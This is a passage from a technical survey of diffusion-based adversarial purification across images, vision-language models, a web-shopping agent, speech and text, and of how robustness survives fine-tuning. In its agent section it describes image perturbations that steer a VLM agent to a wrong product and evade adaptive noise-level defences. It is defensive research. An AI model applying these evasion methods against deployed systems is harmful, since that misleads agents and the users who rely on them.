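1. Draw Gaussian noise, add it to a labelled image and denoise the result in one call.
2. Calculate how the classifier's loss depends on each value of the noise.
3. Move every noise value by a small fixed amount, 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.05 for ImageNet, in the direction that raises the loss.
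4. Denoise the image again with the changed noise, and train the classifier on this version.

This resembles adversarial training, but the maximization changes the defence's own noise instead of the attacker's perturbation. The table compares the unmodified classifier with both kinds of fine-tuning, using a ResNet-110 for CIFAR-10 and a medium-sized transformer for ImageNet.

| Dataset and l2 radius | Unmodified | Random noise | Misleading noise |
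|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 45.2% | 57.0% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 23.0% | 42.8% | 46.6% |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 62% | 68% | 74% |
| ImageNet, 3.0 | 13% | 22% | 29% |

Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for at least half of the total gain in every row. Searching for misleading noise adds another four to seven points. That is not much more than the uncertainty from testing on 500 pictures for CIFAR-10 and 100 for ImageNet, but the extra gain appears at every ImageNet radius and at three of the four CIFAR-10 radii. There was less to gain on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, where certified accuracy at radius 1.25 was already 89.0% without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning with random noise raised it to 89.8%, and fine-tuning with misleading noise raised it to between 90.2% and 92.0%.

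Fine-tuning the classifier adds no assumption about the type of attack. The smoothing certificate remains valid, even for l2 attacks that nobody has tried, though it still proves little about blur or distortion. The user needs the classifier's weights and labelled images from the task.

Choi and colleagues replace the labelled images with ones generated by prompting the text-to-image model with each class name. They first fine-tune the diffusion model on the sum of its usual denoising loss and the classifier's loss on the denoised images. Then they freeze it and fine-tune the classifier on denoised images. The table gives certified accuracy with CLIP at radius 0.5.

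| Dataset | No adaptation | Diffusion model adapted | Both adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 29.6% | 31.8% | 34.2% |
| STL (ten everyday classes) | 55.2% | 66.0% | 66.0% |
| SUN (types of scene) | 28.3% | 30.7% | 32.1% |
| Food (types of dish) | 43.6% | 43.8% | 45.7% |

On STL, the whole gain came from adapting the diffusion model, while on Food almost all of it came from adapting the classifier. In the first stage, the diffusion model learns from one particular classifier's errors, so anyone who later changes the classifier may have to repeat that stage.

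### Training the purifier on attacked images

Ordinary diffusion training doesn't teach the network to remove adversarial perturbations. Retraining can, if the network is given attacked images with added noise and trained to recover the clean originals. *ADBM* trains a diffusion model this way, and *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* also proposes training the denoiser on adversarial examples.

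MAEP, the purifier of Chen and Lu, shows what such an objective can achieve without a diffusion model. During training, the method divides an attacked image x_a into patches of 2 by 2 pixels, hides half of them, and has a network G reconstruct the whole clean image x from the rest. The loss is the sum of the absolute pixel errors,

‖x − G(M ⊙ x_a)‖₁

where M is the mask that hides the patches. In use, the network receives the complete image.

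With matching training data and non-adaptive AutoAttack at 8/255, MAEP had higher accuracy than DiffPure on both small-image datasets.

| Dataset | DiffPure, clean | DiffPure, robust | MAEP, clean | MAEP, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.15% | 87.29% | 92.30% | 88.73% |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.98% | 61.19% | 73.67% | 76.22% |

MAEP also transferred well. A version trained on CIFAR-10 thumbnails and used on ImageNet with a different classifier had 77.84% clean and 70.62% robust accuracy at 4/255, compared with 70.01% and 67.11% for DiffPure with an ImageNet diffusion model. This suggests that a purifier trained on one classifier's adversarial examples can still help another classifier, at least when the attacker ignores the purifier.

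On CIFAR-100, MAEP's accuracy is higher on attacked images than on clean ones, which is a warning sign. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so accuracy under the worst attack can never exceed clean accuracy. Chen and Lu suggest that the network mainly learned to turn attacked images into clean ones. It may then apply a similar correction to clean images, which don't need it. A purifier trained on one family of perturbations may also fail on others. The attacks in these comparisons, PGD and AutoAttack, both make small changes to pixel values. For other kinds of changes, Chen and Lu tested recoloured and naturally corrupted images, on which MAEP lost less accuracy than the diffusion purifiers.

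The comparison with DiffPure could also change if the attacker knows the purifier. DiffPure's 87.29% accuracy in this test is about twice its accuracy under adaptive attacks. After training, MAEP uses no randomness and processes an image in a single pass, so an attacker with its weights could easily calculate exact gradients.

### Reducing the purifier to one step

Retraining can also make a purifier faster. A consistency model learns to produce the same clean image from every point along a denoising path, so it needs only one call to remove the noise, while DiffPure takes about 100 small steps. Developers can train a consistency model by distilling a pretrained diffusion model. This training needs no labels or adversarial examples, so the purifier does not depend on the classifier or on any assumed attack.

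Hedayatnia and colleagues consider using a consistency model to bring denoised images closer to the originals, but they prefer fine-tuning the classifier because retraining a diffusion model takes much more computation. A consistency model would also do little to speed up smoothing, since the standard method already uses one call per noisy copy. In purification, it would cut the number of calls by a factor of about 100. It would also make exact gradients easier to calculate, so a fast purifier may look less robust than a slow one simply because the attack on it is better.

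### Choosing a remedy

The remedies differ in what the user has to supply and in how much of the original independence they give up.

| Remedy | What the user needs | Tied to one classifier? | Assumes a type of attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune the classifier on denoised images | Classifier weights, labelled images | The diffusion model is not | No |
| Adapt a text-to-image model and the classifier | Classifier weights, class names | Yes | No |
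| Search for the alteration (NAPPure) | A formula for each alteration, adversarial examples for tuning | No | Yes |
| Train the purifier on attacked images | Clean images, a classifier and an attack to alter them | Partly | Yes |
| Distil the purifier to one step | Clean images and the original diffusion model | No | No |

Fine-tuning the classifier has the best supporting evidence for someone who has its weights and labelled images, because the certified gains are large and don't depend on the strength of a particular attack. Someone who can use the classifier only through a commercial interface can change only the purifier. Training the purifier on attacked images requires a stand-in classifier to attack, and the user has to guess how closely the stand-in resembles the real classifier and what attackers will do.

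## Vision-language models, software agents, audio and text

Researchers have also used diffusion models to purify inputs to systems that describe images, choose products on web pages, process speech or classify text. These inputs may be much larger than the images the diffusion model generates, or may not be images at all. The right answer may also depend on small details, such as a few strokes of lettering or a faint trace of speech synthesis, which denoising can remove along with the attack.

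### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes a picture and a text prompt and usually answers in text. Its vision encoder turns the picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which a language model processes together with the prompt. An attacker who shifts the embedding can change the caption or answer.

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, designed a purifier for such models, DiffCAP, which sets the noise level separately for each picture:

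1. Calculate the picture's embedding.
2. Add a little Gaussian noise and calculate the embedding again.
3. Measure the cosine similarity between the two embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction.
4. If the similarity is below a threshold τ, add more noise and compare again.
5. Once it reaches τ, denoise the picture with a pretrained diffusion model and pass the result to the vision-language model.

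An attacked picture's embedding should change quickly while noise breaks up the perturbation, then more slowly. To choose τ, Fu and colleagues add noise to pairs of clean and attacked pictures until the similarities for both groups follow the same distribution, then set τ to the clean group's average similarity. The method leaves the published weights of the diffusion model and the vision-language model unchanged, but choosing τ this way requires adversarial examples.

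Two theorems support the method. The first is that, with enough noise, the classifier's most frequent label for an attacked picture is the original one. This is essentially the randomized smoothing guarantee of Cohen and colleagues, and it assumes that the classifier's most frequent label for the clean picture is correct at every noise level, even when almost nothing of the picture remains. The second is that the embedding changes less and less as noise accumulates. But this also happens with pictures that the model still gets wrong, so a stable embedding doesn't show that the perturbation has lost its effect.

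Fu and colleagues tested three models on six datasets and report that DiffCAP beats earlier defences at captioning and question answering and is competitive at classification. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, repeated two of the classification tests with 1,000 pictures each and perturbations of up to 4/255. They found nearly the same accuracy under attack, 80.5% and 80.4% compared with the published 80.9% and 81.1%. They also ran an adaptive attack on DiffCAP as part of a study of software agents.

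CoDefend (Zhu, Hua and colleagues, *CODEFEND*, 2025) fine-tunes InstructPix2Pix, a version of Stable Diffusion that edits pictures according to written instructions, on pairs of attacked and clean pictures so that it learns to remove adversarial noise. A language model also writes a protective prefix for the user's prompt. The attacked picture guides the denoising, so CoDefend doesn't depend on a chosen noise level the way DiffPure does, but the perturbation can influence every step. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) found no published adaptive attack that has broken CoDefend.

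### An agent that reads web pages

Some software agents use a vision-language model to look at a web page and decide what to do next. Anyone who supplies a picture for the page can try to influence the decision. Lin and colleagues tested diffusion purifiers on an agent that uses Qwen3-VL-8B, a public vision-language model.

The agent had two tasks. In one, it answered questions about text in photographs from the TextVQA dataset. In the other, it had to pick a requested product from five product cards on a web-shop page of 960 by 540 pixels. The attacker altered the photograph on a wrong card to make the agent choose that card. All the purifiers used the same unmodified diffusion model, trained on ImageNet pictures of 256 by 256 pixels.

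Large pictures are usually shrunk to fit such a model, which destroys small lettering. On TextVQA, shrinking and purifying lowered clean accuracy by 35.7 percentage points (95% interval 29.5 to 42.0). Lin and colleagues instead split the picture into overlapping tiles at its original resolution, purified each tile and blended the results. With the same purifier, this lowered clean accuracy by 4.0 points (0.5 to 7.6).

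The 4.0-point loss depends on a vote over 20 purifications. With an average over four, the loss was 10.8 points. Tiling also worked less well with a second vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. With that model, the loss from shrinking was 58.8 points, 32.3 more than from tiling, so the loss from tiling must have been about 26 points.

The web-shop attacks were stronger than those in most image tests. They could change each pixel value by up to 64/255, which is visible, and Lin and colleagues optimized some of them to survive compression, rescaling, blur and noise. The products remained recognizable to people. The test compared three ways of choosing the noise level, besides a single fixed level for the whole page:

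- Divide-and-Conquer uses a timestep of 0.4 inside a mask covering the 15% of the page with the highest attention values, and 0.2 elsewhere.
- SSNI estimates a suitable level from the input, here separately for each tile.
- DiffCAP adds noise until the embedding stabilizes.

The table gives accuracy against an attacker who knows only the agent's model and against one who also knows the defence, with 95% intervals in brackets. The clean loss is measured in percentage points on 200 unattacked pages.

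| Defence | Attacked pages | Clean loss | Defence unknown | Defence known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide-and-Conquer | 60 | 3.0 | 87.5% (79.2–94.2) | 57.5% (45.0–70.0) |
| The same, with more noise outside the mask | 60 | 5.3 | 89.2% (81.7–95.8) | 80.8% (70.8–90.0) |
| Fixed timestep of 0.2 | 60 | 4.0 | 85.0% (75.0–93.3) | 50.8% (38.3–63.3) |
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 60 | 3.0 | 40.0% (28.3–51.7) | 8.3% (1.7–16.7) |
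| Random noise without denoising | 60 | 3.4 | 39.6% (28.3–51.3) | 12.1% (5.0–20.0) |
| SSNI | 20 | 2.5 | 45.0% (25.0–65.0) | 30.0% (10.0–50.0) |
| DiffCAP | 20 | 1.0 | 25.0% (10.0–45.0) | 10.0% (0.0–25.0) |

Diffusion purifiers with enough noise were far more accurate than JPEG compression for a similar loss of accuracy on clean inputs, whether or not the attacker knew about them, but DiffCAP was not. It scored 30.0% across all 60 pages against attackers who didn't know about the defence. Without any defence, the attack succeeded on 43 of the 60 pages, so the agent was right on at most 28.3%. DiffCAP therefore provided practically no protection, and none of the five variants that Lin and colleagues tried exceeded 35.0%. This is probably because a perturbation designed to survive noise leaves the embedding stable from the start, so DiffCAP stops adding noise too early.

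### The global noise level on web-shop pages

Lin and colleagues found that the overall amount of noise accounts for the purifiers' robustness on these pages. Removing the mask from Divide-and-Conquer, so the whole page received the lower noise level, changed robust accuracy by 3.3 points (−1.7 to 9.2). On 273 further pages, with products the agent had not seen during development, the difference was 1.6 points (−0.7 to 4.0).

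Estimating the noise level made SSNI less robust than using a fixed one. A fixed timestep of 0.175 gave the same clean accuracy and was 18.3 points more robust (8.3 to 30.0). On the further pages, the gap was 17.9 points. SSNI chose an average timestep of 0.048 on attacked pages. With the linear noise schedule described earlier, that adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.08 for pixels from 0 to 1, although the attack could change a pixel by 0.25. A timestep of 0.175 gives a standard deviation of 0.31. SSNI couldn't detect the need for more noise because a smooth perturbation looks like ordinary picture content. Its estimate rose by only about 1% on the attacked photographs.

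Results for fixed levels follow the same rise and fall as on CIFAR-10.

| Timestep | Clean loss | Accuracy, defence unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.4 points | 27.1% |
| 0.1 | 1.0 points | 51.7% |
| 0.2 | 4.0 points | 85.0% |
| 0.3 | 7.0 points | 88.3% |
| 0.4 | 15.5 points | 81.7% |

The adaptive attack is further evidence that the noise level matters. The two versions of Divide-and-Conquer differ only in the final timestep of the noise outside the mask, which is 0.2 in one and 0.3 in the other. They are almost equally robust when the attacker doesn't know the defence, but 23 points apart when the attacker does. As in Lee and Kim's experiments on CIFAR-10, a weak attack would have led the designer to choose too little noise.

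The finding may not extend to small perturbations, for which an estimated noise level worked about as well as a fixed one on TextVQA. With changes of up to 8/255 and an attacker who didn't know the defence, SSNI scored 84.7% and Divide-and-Conquer 87.6%, compared with 60.6% for DiffCAP and 22.8% for the undefended agent.

### How far to trust the agent results

Lin and colleagues calculated exact gradients through the diffusion purifiers and approximated the gradient only for JPEG compression. But they averaged each gradient over two purifications, far fewer than the 20 or more in the test procedure described earlier. They treat the purifiers' adaptive scores as upper bounds. With a fixed timestep of 0.2, running the attack three times as long on 20 pages lowered accuracy from 95.0% to 80.0%, so the shorter attack had not converged. The 95.0% is far above the 50.8% measured on all 60 pages,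 so the check may have used unusually easy pages or only part of the attack.

The product photographs came from ImageNet, the dataset the diffusion model was trained on. The agent relied on these photographs to answer. When Lin and colleagues blanked out the photograph of the requested product, accuracy fell to 21.0%, about the same as guessing among five cards. Purifying only the photographs reduced clean accuracy as much as purifying the whole page. The web-shop result therefore supports reusing the diffusion model on large pages whose important parts resemble its training data. It is weaker evidence for pages where the agent has to read small print or recognize an icon.

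The purifier takes about a second per pass on a web-shop page because four denoising steps were enough. The original 200-step version of Divide-and-Conquer took 45.57 seconds and was no more robust against attackers who didn't know the defence.

### Speech commands

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023) extended the method to audio in *Defending Against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*. Their purifier, AudioPure, protects a classifier of spoken commands using DiffWave, a pretrained diffusion model for sound, without further training. AudioPure adds a small, fixed amount of noise to the recording's waveform, and DiffWave then removes it. The classifier converts the purified waveform into a spectrogram, which shows how strong each frequency is over time.

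An image diffusion model could also purify the spectrogram. Wu and colleagues tried this with a model trained on spectrograms, but purifying the waveform was more effective. An image model also takes inputs of a fixed width and height, whereas recordings vary in length.

Copying DiffPure's reverse process unchanged left audible noise and lowered accuracy. Wu and colleagues traced this partly to the random term in each denoising step. DiffPure adds noise of variance β_n at step n, but AudioPure uses the smaller variance

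β_n · (1 − ᾱ_{n−1}) / (1 − ᾱ_n)

where ᾱ_n is the share of the signal's variance left after n noising steps. The reduction is greatest in the last few steps, when little denoising remains to remove the fresh noise. Earlier work had found that the choice between the two variances hardly matters for images. A purifier can therefore need adjustment in a new medium even when its pretrained weights fit.

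AudioPure's robust accuracy was up to 20 points higher than adversarial training's. Wu and colleagues measured this with an adaptive attack based on the adjoint method, which later proved too weak against DiffPure, so the advantage may shrink under a better attack. This problem doesn't affect their result for randomized smoothing with the diffusion model, where certified accuracy was more than five points higher than that of the defences they compared it with.

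### Detecting synthetic speech

Purification is riskier when the protected model is an audio deepfake detector, which distinguishes synthetic voices from real recordings by subtle traces of the synthesis. An attacker adds a small perturbation to a synthetic recording to make it pass as real. Denoising can remove this perturbation, but it can also remove the traces of synthesis.

Kayhan and Yan (2026), in *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, therefore purify strongly only when a recording looks suspicious. Their method, DGAP, first purifies the recording lightly and measures how far the detector's score for "real speech" falls:

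d = s(v) − s(v̂)

Here v is the recording, v̂ the lightly purified version and s the score. If d exceeds a threshold, DGAP purifies the original recording again with much more noise. Otherwise the detector receives the recording unchanged. The threshold is the average fall for unattacked recordings plus a chosen number of standard deviations.

Kayhan and Yan left the detector's weights unchanged and fine-tuned a public image diffusion model on about 55,000 spectrogram sections from real and synthetic speech. They included synthetic speech so that the model would learn to reproduce the traces of synthesis too. None of this audio was adversarial, but they used adversarial recordings to choose the two noise levels and the threshold.

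They tested three detectors under three attacks that were not adapted to the defence. The table gives the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where a detector accepts synthetic speech as often as it rejects real speech. Lower is better, and results under attack are averaged over all three attacks. "Fixed" means DiffPure with the same diffusion model.

| Detector | Clean: none | Clean: fixed | Clean: DGAP | Attacked: none | Attacked: fixed | Attacked: DGAP |
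|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 1.2% | 4.1% | 1.8% | 52.6% | 8.4% | 3.8% |
| RawGAT-ST | 1.3% | 3.2% | 1.7% | 22.7% | 8.1% | 3.5% |
| Res-TSSDNet | 2.2% | 4.5% | 2.8% | 48.7% | 25.2% | 18.8% |

Checking for suspicious recordings first, and purifying only those, makes strong purification usable. In a development test with AASIST using DGAP's stronger noise level, Kayhan and Yan measured a clean error rate of 6.3% when they purified every recording and 2.3% when they purified only suspicious ones.

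An attacker who knows about the check can evade it by keeping d just below the threshold. DGAP flagged at least 90% of the adversarial recordings in the ordinary tests, but only about a third under an adaptive attack. Under that attack, its error rate on AASIST rose to 25.0%, compared with 16.7% for simple quantization, which rounds the sound values. On RawGAT-ST, DGAP still had the lowest error rate at 13.3%, but fixed purification had 14.2%, a difference of one recording in 120.

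Even these figures probably overstate how well the diffusion purifiers work, because Kayhan and Yan used the identity approximation for the gradients. That approximation suits rounding but not diffusion, so exact gradients could widen quantization's lead on AASIST. Purification is also slow, taking 6 to 9 seconds for the light pass alone.

### Text

Gaussian noise can't be added directly to words as it can to pixels. A slightly brighter pixel is still a valid pixel, but the numbers assigned to words in a vocabulary are arbitrary, so adding noise to a word's number would produce an unrelated word. Attacks on text classifiers also differ from attacks on images. The attacker misspells words, swaps in synonyms or rephrases sentences until the label changes.

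One solution is to mask words instead of adding noise to them. Alotaibi and Ahmed describe a defence called MaskPure, which randomly masks parts of the input and fills the gaps using a masked language model, which is trained for that task. It repeats this several times with different random masks. The share of masked words corresponds roughly to the noise level in diffusion. This comes close to reusing an unmodified model trained on clean data, but a masked language model doesn't denoise gradually over many noise levels as a diffusion model does.

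The other solution is to add Gaussian noise after the words have been converted to numbers. *DiffuseDef* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) places a small diffusion model between a text classifier's encoder and its final layer, and trains it on the frozen encoder's internal values for clean text. When the classifier receives an input, the defence makes ten slightly noisy copies of the encoder's values for it, runs five denoising steps on each copy and classifies the average. The defence adds only one step's worth of noise, with a standard deviation of 0.01, so the five denoising steps can remove more than it added, possibly including part of the change caused by the attack.

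DiffuseDef adds a diffusion layer to a text classifier. On AG News, a dataset of news articles sorted by topic, the layer raised an adversarially trained classifier's accuracy from 54.7% to 84.5% under TextFooler, a common attack that replaces words with synonyms. Clean accuracy stayed at about 95%, and TextFooler needed about twice as many queries per successful attack. Gains were similar under two other attacks and on a dataset of film reviews. But the encoder had already received adversarial training, and the diffusion layer has to be trained anew for each encoder, so DiffuseDef uses the training method of diffusion models but not a published diffusion model.

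TextFooler queries the whole defended system, but it doesn't use gradients through the denoiser. Li and colleagues also tested two attacks that have access to the model's weights. However, Alotaibi and Ahmed found no published attack that broke DiffuseDef or MaskPure by calculating gradients through the purifier. For images, such attacks sharply lowered DiffPure's measured robustness, so the lack of a successful one against the text purifiers is weak evidence that they are robust.

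### Conditions for success

The purifiers work best when the diffusion model receives data in the form and at the scale it was trained on. For screenshots, this means using tiles at the original resolution. For speech commands, it meant using a waveform model. If no suitable model exists, as for a text encoder's internal values, someone has to train one.

The diffusion model must also regenerate the details that determine the answer. It can do so for a product photograph that resembles ImageNet, but less reliably for small lettering. Traces of speech synthesis are harder still, because a model trained only on real speech would tend to replace them with natural sound. This requirement is more specific than general similarity between datasets, since a purified page or recording can look or sound right even when it has lost those details.

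Finally, the defence must add enough noise even when an attacker tries to make the input look harmless. DiffCAP, SSNI and DGAP all measure the input to decide how much noise to add, and attacks kept all three measurements low. SSNI and DiffCAP failed in this way even when the attacker didn't know about them. Adding a fixed amount of noise to every input reduces clean accuracy somewhat, but it prevents an attacker from lowering the noise level. Sun and colleagues addressed the same weakness in randomized smoothing by certifying the network that predicts the noise level. None of the three purifiers has a comparable guarantee for its noise setting.

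## Which properties of a pretrained model survive reuse

A diffusion model used as a purifier does a job it wasn't trained for. Developers of image classifiers have reused pretrained networks for much longer, often by taking one trained on ImageNet or on pictures from the web and adapting it to a task with less data. Experiments on these adapted classifiers show which strengths and weaknesses of the original network carry over.

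A user can place a pretrained model inside a larger system without changing its weights, as DiffPure does. They can also train only a new head on the frozen model's internal features, or fine-tune all the weights on new data.

Whether a property survives reuse depends on what determines it. A model's output for a particular input depends only on the model. Its accuracy also depends on the data, so a network that denoises photographs well may do badly on images of skin lesions. Its robustness depends on the attacker too, so it can fall even if the model and the data stay the same.

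| Property | Frozen in a larger system | New head on frozen features | All weights fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output for a given input | Unchanged | Same features, new answers | Can change |
| Accuracy on a kind of data | Unchanged on that data, but the system may receive other data | Depends on whether the features suit the new task | Usually rises on the new data, can fall elsewhere |
| Robustness to attack | Has to be measured for the whole system | Partly inherited, if the original was robust | Mostly lost, unless fine-tuning includes attacks |

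### Training a head on frozen features

A head can use only the information in the frozen features. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) tested whether adversarial training makes these features more useful. They trained linear heads on 12 datasets, using ImageNet networks with and without adversarial training.

Adversarially trained networks are less accurate than standard ones on ImageNet, but their features gave higher average accuracy on unattacked images in all 12 datasets. The gains were largest on small images, where accuracy rose from 81.29% to 95.50% on CIFAR-10 and from 60.08% to 81.16% on CIFAR-100. On three datasets, the difference was less than 0.25 percentage points.

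The best strength of adversarial training varied widely between datasets. The best l2 limit was 3.0 for CIFAR-10 and 1.0 for CIFAR-100, but about ten times smaller for most of the others. Salman and colleagues suspect that strong adversarial training makes a network ignore fine details that some tasks need. To test this, they shrank the pictures in every dataset to CIFAR-10's size and enlarged them again. Changing the strength of adversarial training then had much more similar effects across the datasets, which supports their explanation.

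These results concern accuracy on unattacked images. Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023) measured how much robustness carries over in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*. They adapted adversarially trained ImageNet transformers to CIFAR-10 and to Caltech256, a dataset of everyday objects, using six methods that ranged from training only a linear head to fine-tuning every weight. They then attacked the adapted models with perturbations of up to 8/255.

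Every method kept some robustness when the training images were clean. On Caltech256, training only the head kept at least 20% more robustness than any other method, with similar accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, it had no clear advantage in robustness and was less accurate on clean images, probably because the ImageNet features suited CIFAR-10 less well.

Hua and colleagues then repeated the adaptation with adversarial training and calculated what share of the final robustness this training added. On Caltech256, the share was 99% when they fine-tuned the whole transformer, so almost none of its robustness was inherited from the pretrained model. When they trained only a head on frozen features, the share was 13%, so most of the robustness was inherited.

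A model can inherit robustness only from a pretrained network that is already robust. When Hua and colleagues started from an ordinary ImageNet network, even adversarially trained heads stayed below 5% robust accuracy on both datasets. Starting from CLIP, which was trained on far more images, didn't help. A smaller, adversarially trained network was a much better starting point.

### Inherited weaknesses

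Freezing a network also preserves its weaknesses. *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness* (Zhang, Sang and colleagues, 2021) compares classifiers trained from scratch with classifiers that started from an ordinary ImageNet network. The table shows accuracy on clean and attacked images for three of the paper's seven datasets.

| Dataset | From scratch, clean | From scratch, attacked | Head only, clean | Head only, attacked | All weights, clean | All weights, attacked |
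|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 60.62% | 40.23% | 86.45% | 3.38% | 89.78% | 15.70% |
| Food | 74.52% | 28.24% | 58.59% | 0.74% | 78.93% | 22.30% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.44% | 57.33% | 78.48% | 0.00% | 95.54% | 1.34% |

Pretraining with full fine-tuning raised clean accuracy on Pets by 29 points but cut accuracy under attack by more than half. On CIFAR-10, it barely changed clean accuracy and removed almost all resistance to the attack.

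The perturbations in this test were very small, with an l-infinity limit one sixteenth of the usual 8/255. The paper gives the limit only as 0.5, which must refer to brightness levels from 0 to 255, because a change of half the full range could turn any picture plain grey. When Zhang and colleagues raised the limit to 2, the CIFAR-10 classifier trained from scratch also fell to 1.14%, so training from scratch makes a classifier less fragile but not robust in the usual sense.

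Zhang and colleagues state that the fine-tuned classifiers were less robust under every attack, but two of their results contradict this. Under AutoAttack on Flowers, the fine-tuned classifier scored 11.35%, compared with 3.48% for the one trained from scratch. On Food, the fine-tuned classifier scored slightly higher under a stronger single-step attack.

One test of whether the fine-tuned classifiers' weakness came from the pretrained network used a universal perturbation, a single pattern that misleads a network on most images. The perturbation was calculated on the pretrained network alone, then added to images from the new tasks. It sharply reduced the accuracy of the fine-tuned classifiers but hardly affected those trained from scratch. An attacker can therefore prepare an attack from public weights without seeing the classifier built on them.

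Zhang and colleagues recommend full fine-tuning because it was more robust than training only a head, whereas Hua and colleagues found that training only the head preserved robustness better. These findings are consistent because the two groups started from different networks. Training only the head freezes the pretrained features, which helps robustness if the original network is already robust but hurts it otherwise.

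Diffusion features seem to fall between these cases, since the heads that Yagoda and colleagues trained on them had only a little robustness.

### Fine-tuning all the weights

Fine-tuning can remove a pretrained model's weaknesses or its strengths. In the 2020 transfer experiments, adversarially trained networks kept a clean-accuracy advantage of only about one point on CIFAR-10 when all the weights were fine-tuned (98.70%, against 97.72% for ordinary networks), less than when some weights were frozen. On Flowers and Pets, ordinary networks were very slightly ahead.

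In *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Yamada and Otani (2022) studied robustness to non-adversarial image corruptions such as noise, blur and snow. They compared two ResNet-50 networks, trained on altered images to resist corruption, with an ordinary ResNet-50 and an ordinary Swin transformer of similar size.

Much of the added robustness carried over to a new task when the networks were frozen. The table shows the relative loss of performance under noise, so lower values are better.

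| Frozen network | Object detection | Labelling every pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 36.1% | 49.0% |
| ResNet-50 trained with difficult noise (ANT) | 21.9% | 17.8% |
| ResNet-50 trained with varied distortions (DeepAug+) | 16.4% | 20.1% |
| Ordinary Swin transformer | 18.0% | 13.6% |

After full fine-tuning, the two specially trained networks still did better than the ordinary ResNet-50 on these tasks, but the Swin transformer did best. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary ResNet-50 lost the least accuracy under corruption, so the special training no longer helped. Yamada and Otani, who compared only two architectures, suggest that robustness due to a network's architecture survives fine-tuning better than robustness stored in its weights, because fine-tuning changes only the weights.

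Lower learning rates, which change the weights less at each step, preserved more of the robustness. But with the same amount of computation, they also gave lower accuracy on clean images. In object detection, accuracy on corrupted images was lower too, so the smaller relative loss was of little use there.

Robustness on the original task can also poorly predict robustness on the next one. Yamada and Otani compared four ResNet-50 networks with different strengths of adversarial training. The network with the weakest adversarial training lost the least accuracy to corruption on ImageNet, but it lost the most performance to corruption after fine-tuning for the two new tasks. Part of the reversal may be because the other networks were less accurate on clean images and so had less performance to lose.

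### The largest pretraining datasets

The most dramatic losses so far come from a benchmark of accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of pictures. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, call it ImageNet-RIB. It uses eight variants of ImageNet, including sketches, cartoons, corrupted photographs and objects seen from unusual angles. The procedure is:

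1. Measure the pretrained network's accuracy on all eight datasets.
2. Fine-tune a copy on one of them.
3. Measure the copy's accuracy on the other seven and calculate the average change.
4. Repeat with each dataset in turn, and average the eight results.

For fine-tuning on dataset i, the average change is

RI_i = 1/(n − 1) · Σ_{j≠i} (A_i^(j) − A_pre^(j))

where n is 8, A_pre^(j) is the original accuracy on dataset j, and A_i^(j) is the accuracy on it after fine-tuning on dataset i. A negative value means that the network got worse at the kinds of picture it didn't practise on.

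The next table gives average accuracies for the transformer ViT-B/16 with four kinds of pretraining. The accuracies after fine-tuning are calculated from the starting accuracy and the average change that Hwang and colleagues report.

| Pretraining data | Before | Head only | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K, with augmentation | 42.7% | 43.4% | 44.0% |
| ImageNet-21K, with augmentation (14 million images) | 57.8% | 57.5% | 52.3% |
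| OpenAI's internal dataset (400 million images) | 60.6% | 58.6% | 22.6% |
| LAION-2B (2 billion images) | 61.5% | 59.5% | 23.4% |

The networks with the highest accuracy before fine-tuning had the lowest accuracy afterwards. Hwang and colleagues found the same pattern in a smaller architecture that they fine-tuned directly from CLIP pretraining. Fine-tuning lowered average accuracy by 7.3 points in the version pretrained on 100 million LAION images, 23.8 points in the 400-million-image version and 33.0 points in the 2-billion-image version. Fine-tuning the 2-billion-image version on photographs of cars reduced its ImageNet accuracy from 66.6% to 6.8%.

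The size of the fine-tuning dataset seems to matter a lot. All the networks in the table were fine-tuned on the full ImageNet training set without collapsing. When Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP network on ImageNet subsets with fewer images per class, accuracy fell both on ImageNet and on its variants. The supervised networks they tested didn't collapse, so the finding may be specific to CLIP pretraining.

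The loss also depends heavily on the training settings. With the AdamW optimizer and a learning rate of 0.00001, the LAION-2B network lost only 4.8 points, compared with 38.1 under the original settings. Its accuracy would then be about 57%, well above the 44.0% that the ImageNet-1K network reached with the original settings. Hwang and colleagues note that the networks pretrained on LAION-2B and OpenAI's data still ranked lowest, but this probably refers to the size of the loss, not the remaining accuracy. The result supports testing a large pretrained network after fine-tuning much more strongly than it supports starting from a small one.

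The number of trainable weights doesn't reliably predict the damage. The LAION-2B network in the table lost only 3.6 points with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. But when Hwang and colleagues applied LoRA to a CLIP network that classified images by comparing them with text, it lost 52.5 points, leaving an accuracy of about 1%. The same network lost 37.4 points with full fine-tuning. Such a complete failure suggests unsuitable training settings, but it also shows that using LoRA doesn't guarantee a small loss.

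The cause of the collapse is unknown. One layer's features changed especially strongly, so Hwang and colleagues froze that layer during fine-tuning, but the loss grew from 38.1 to 50.1 points. Averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned networks reduced the loss to 17.9 points, still far more than the 2.0 points from training only a head. However, training only a head generally gives worse results on the new task.

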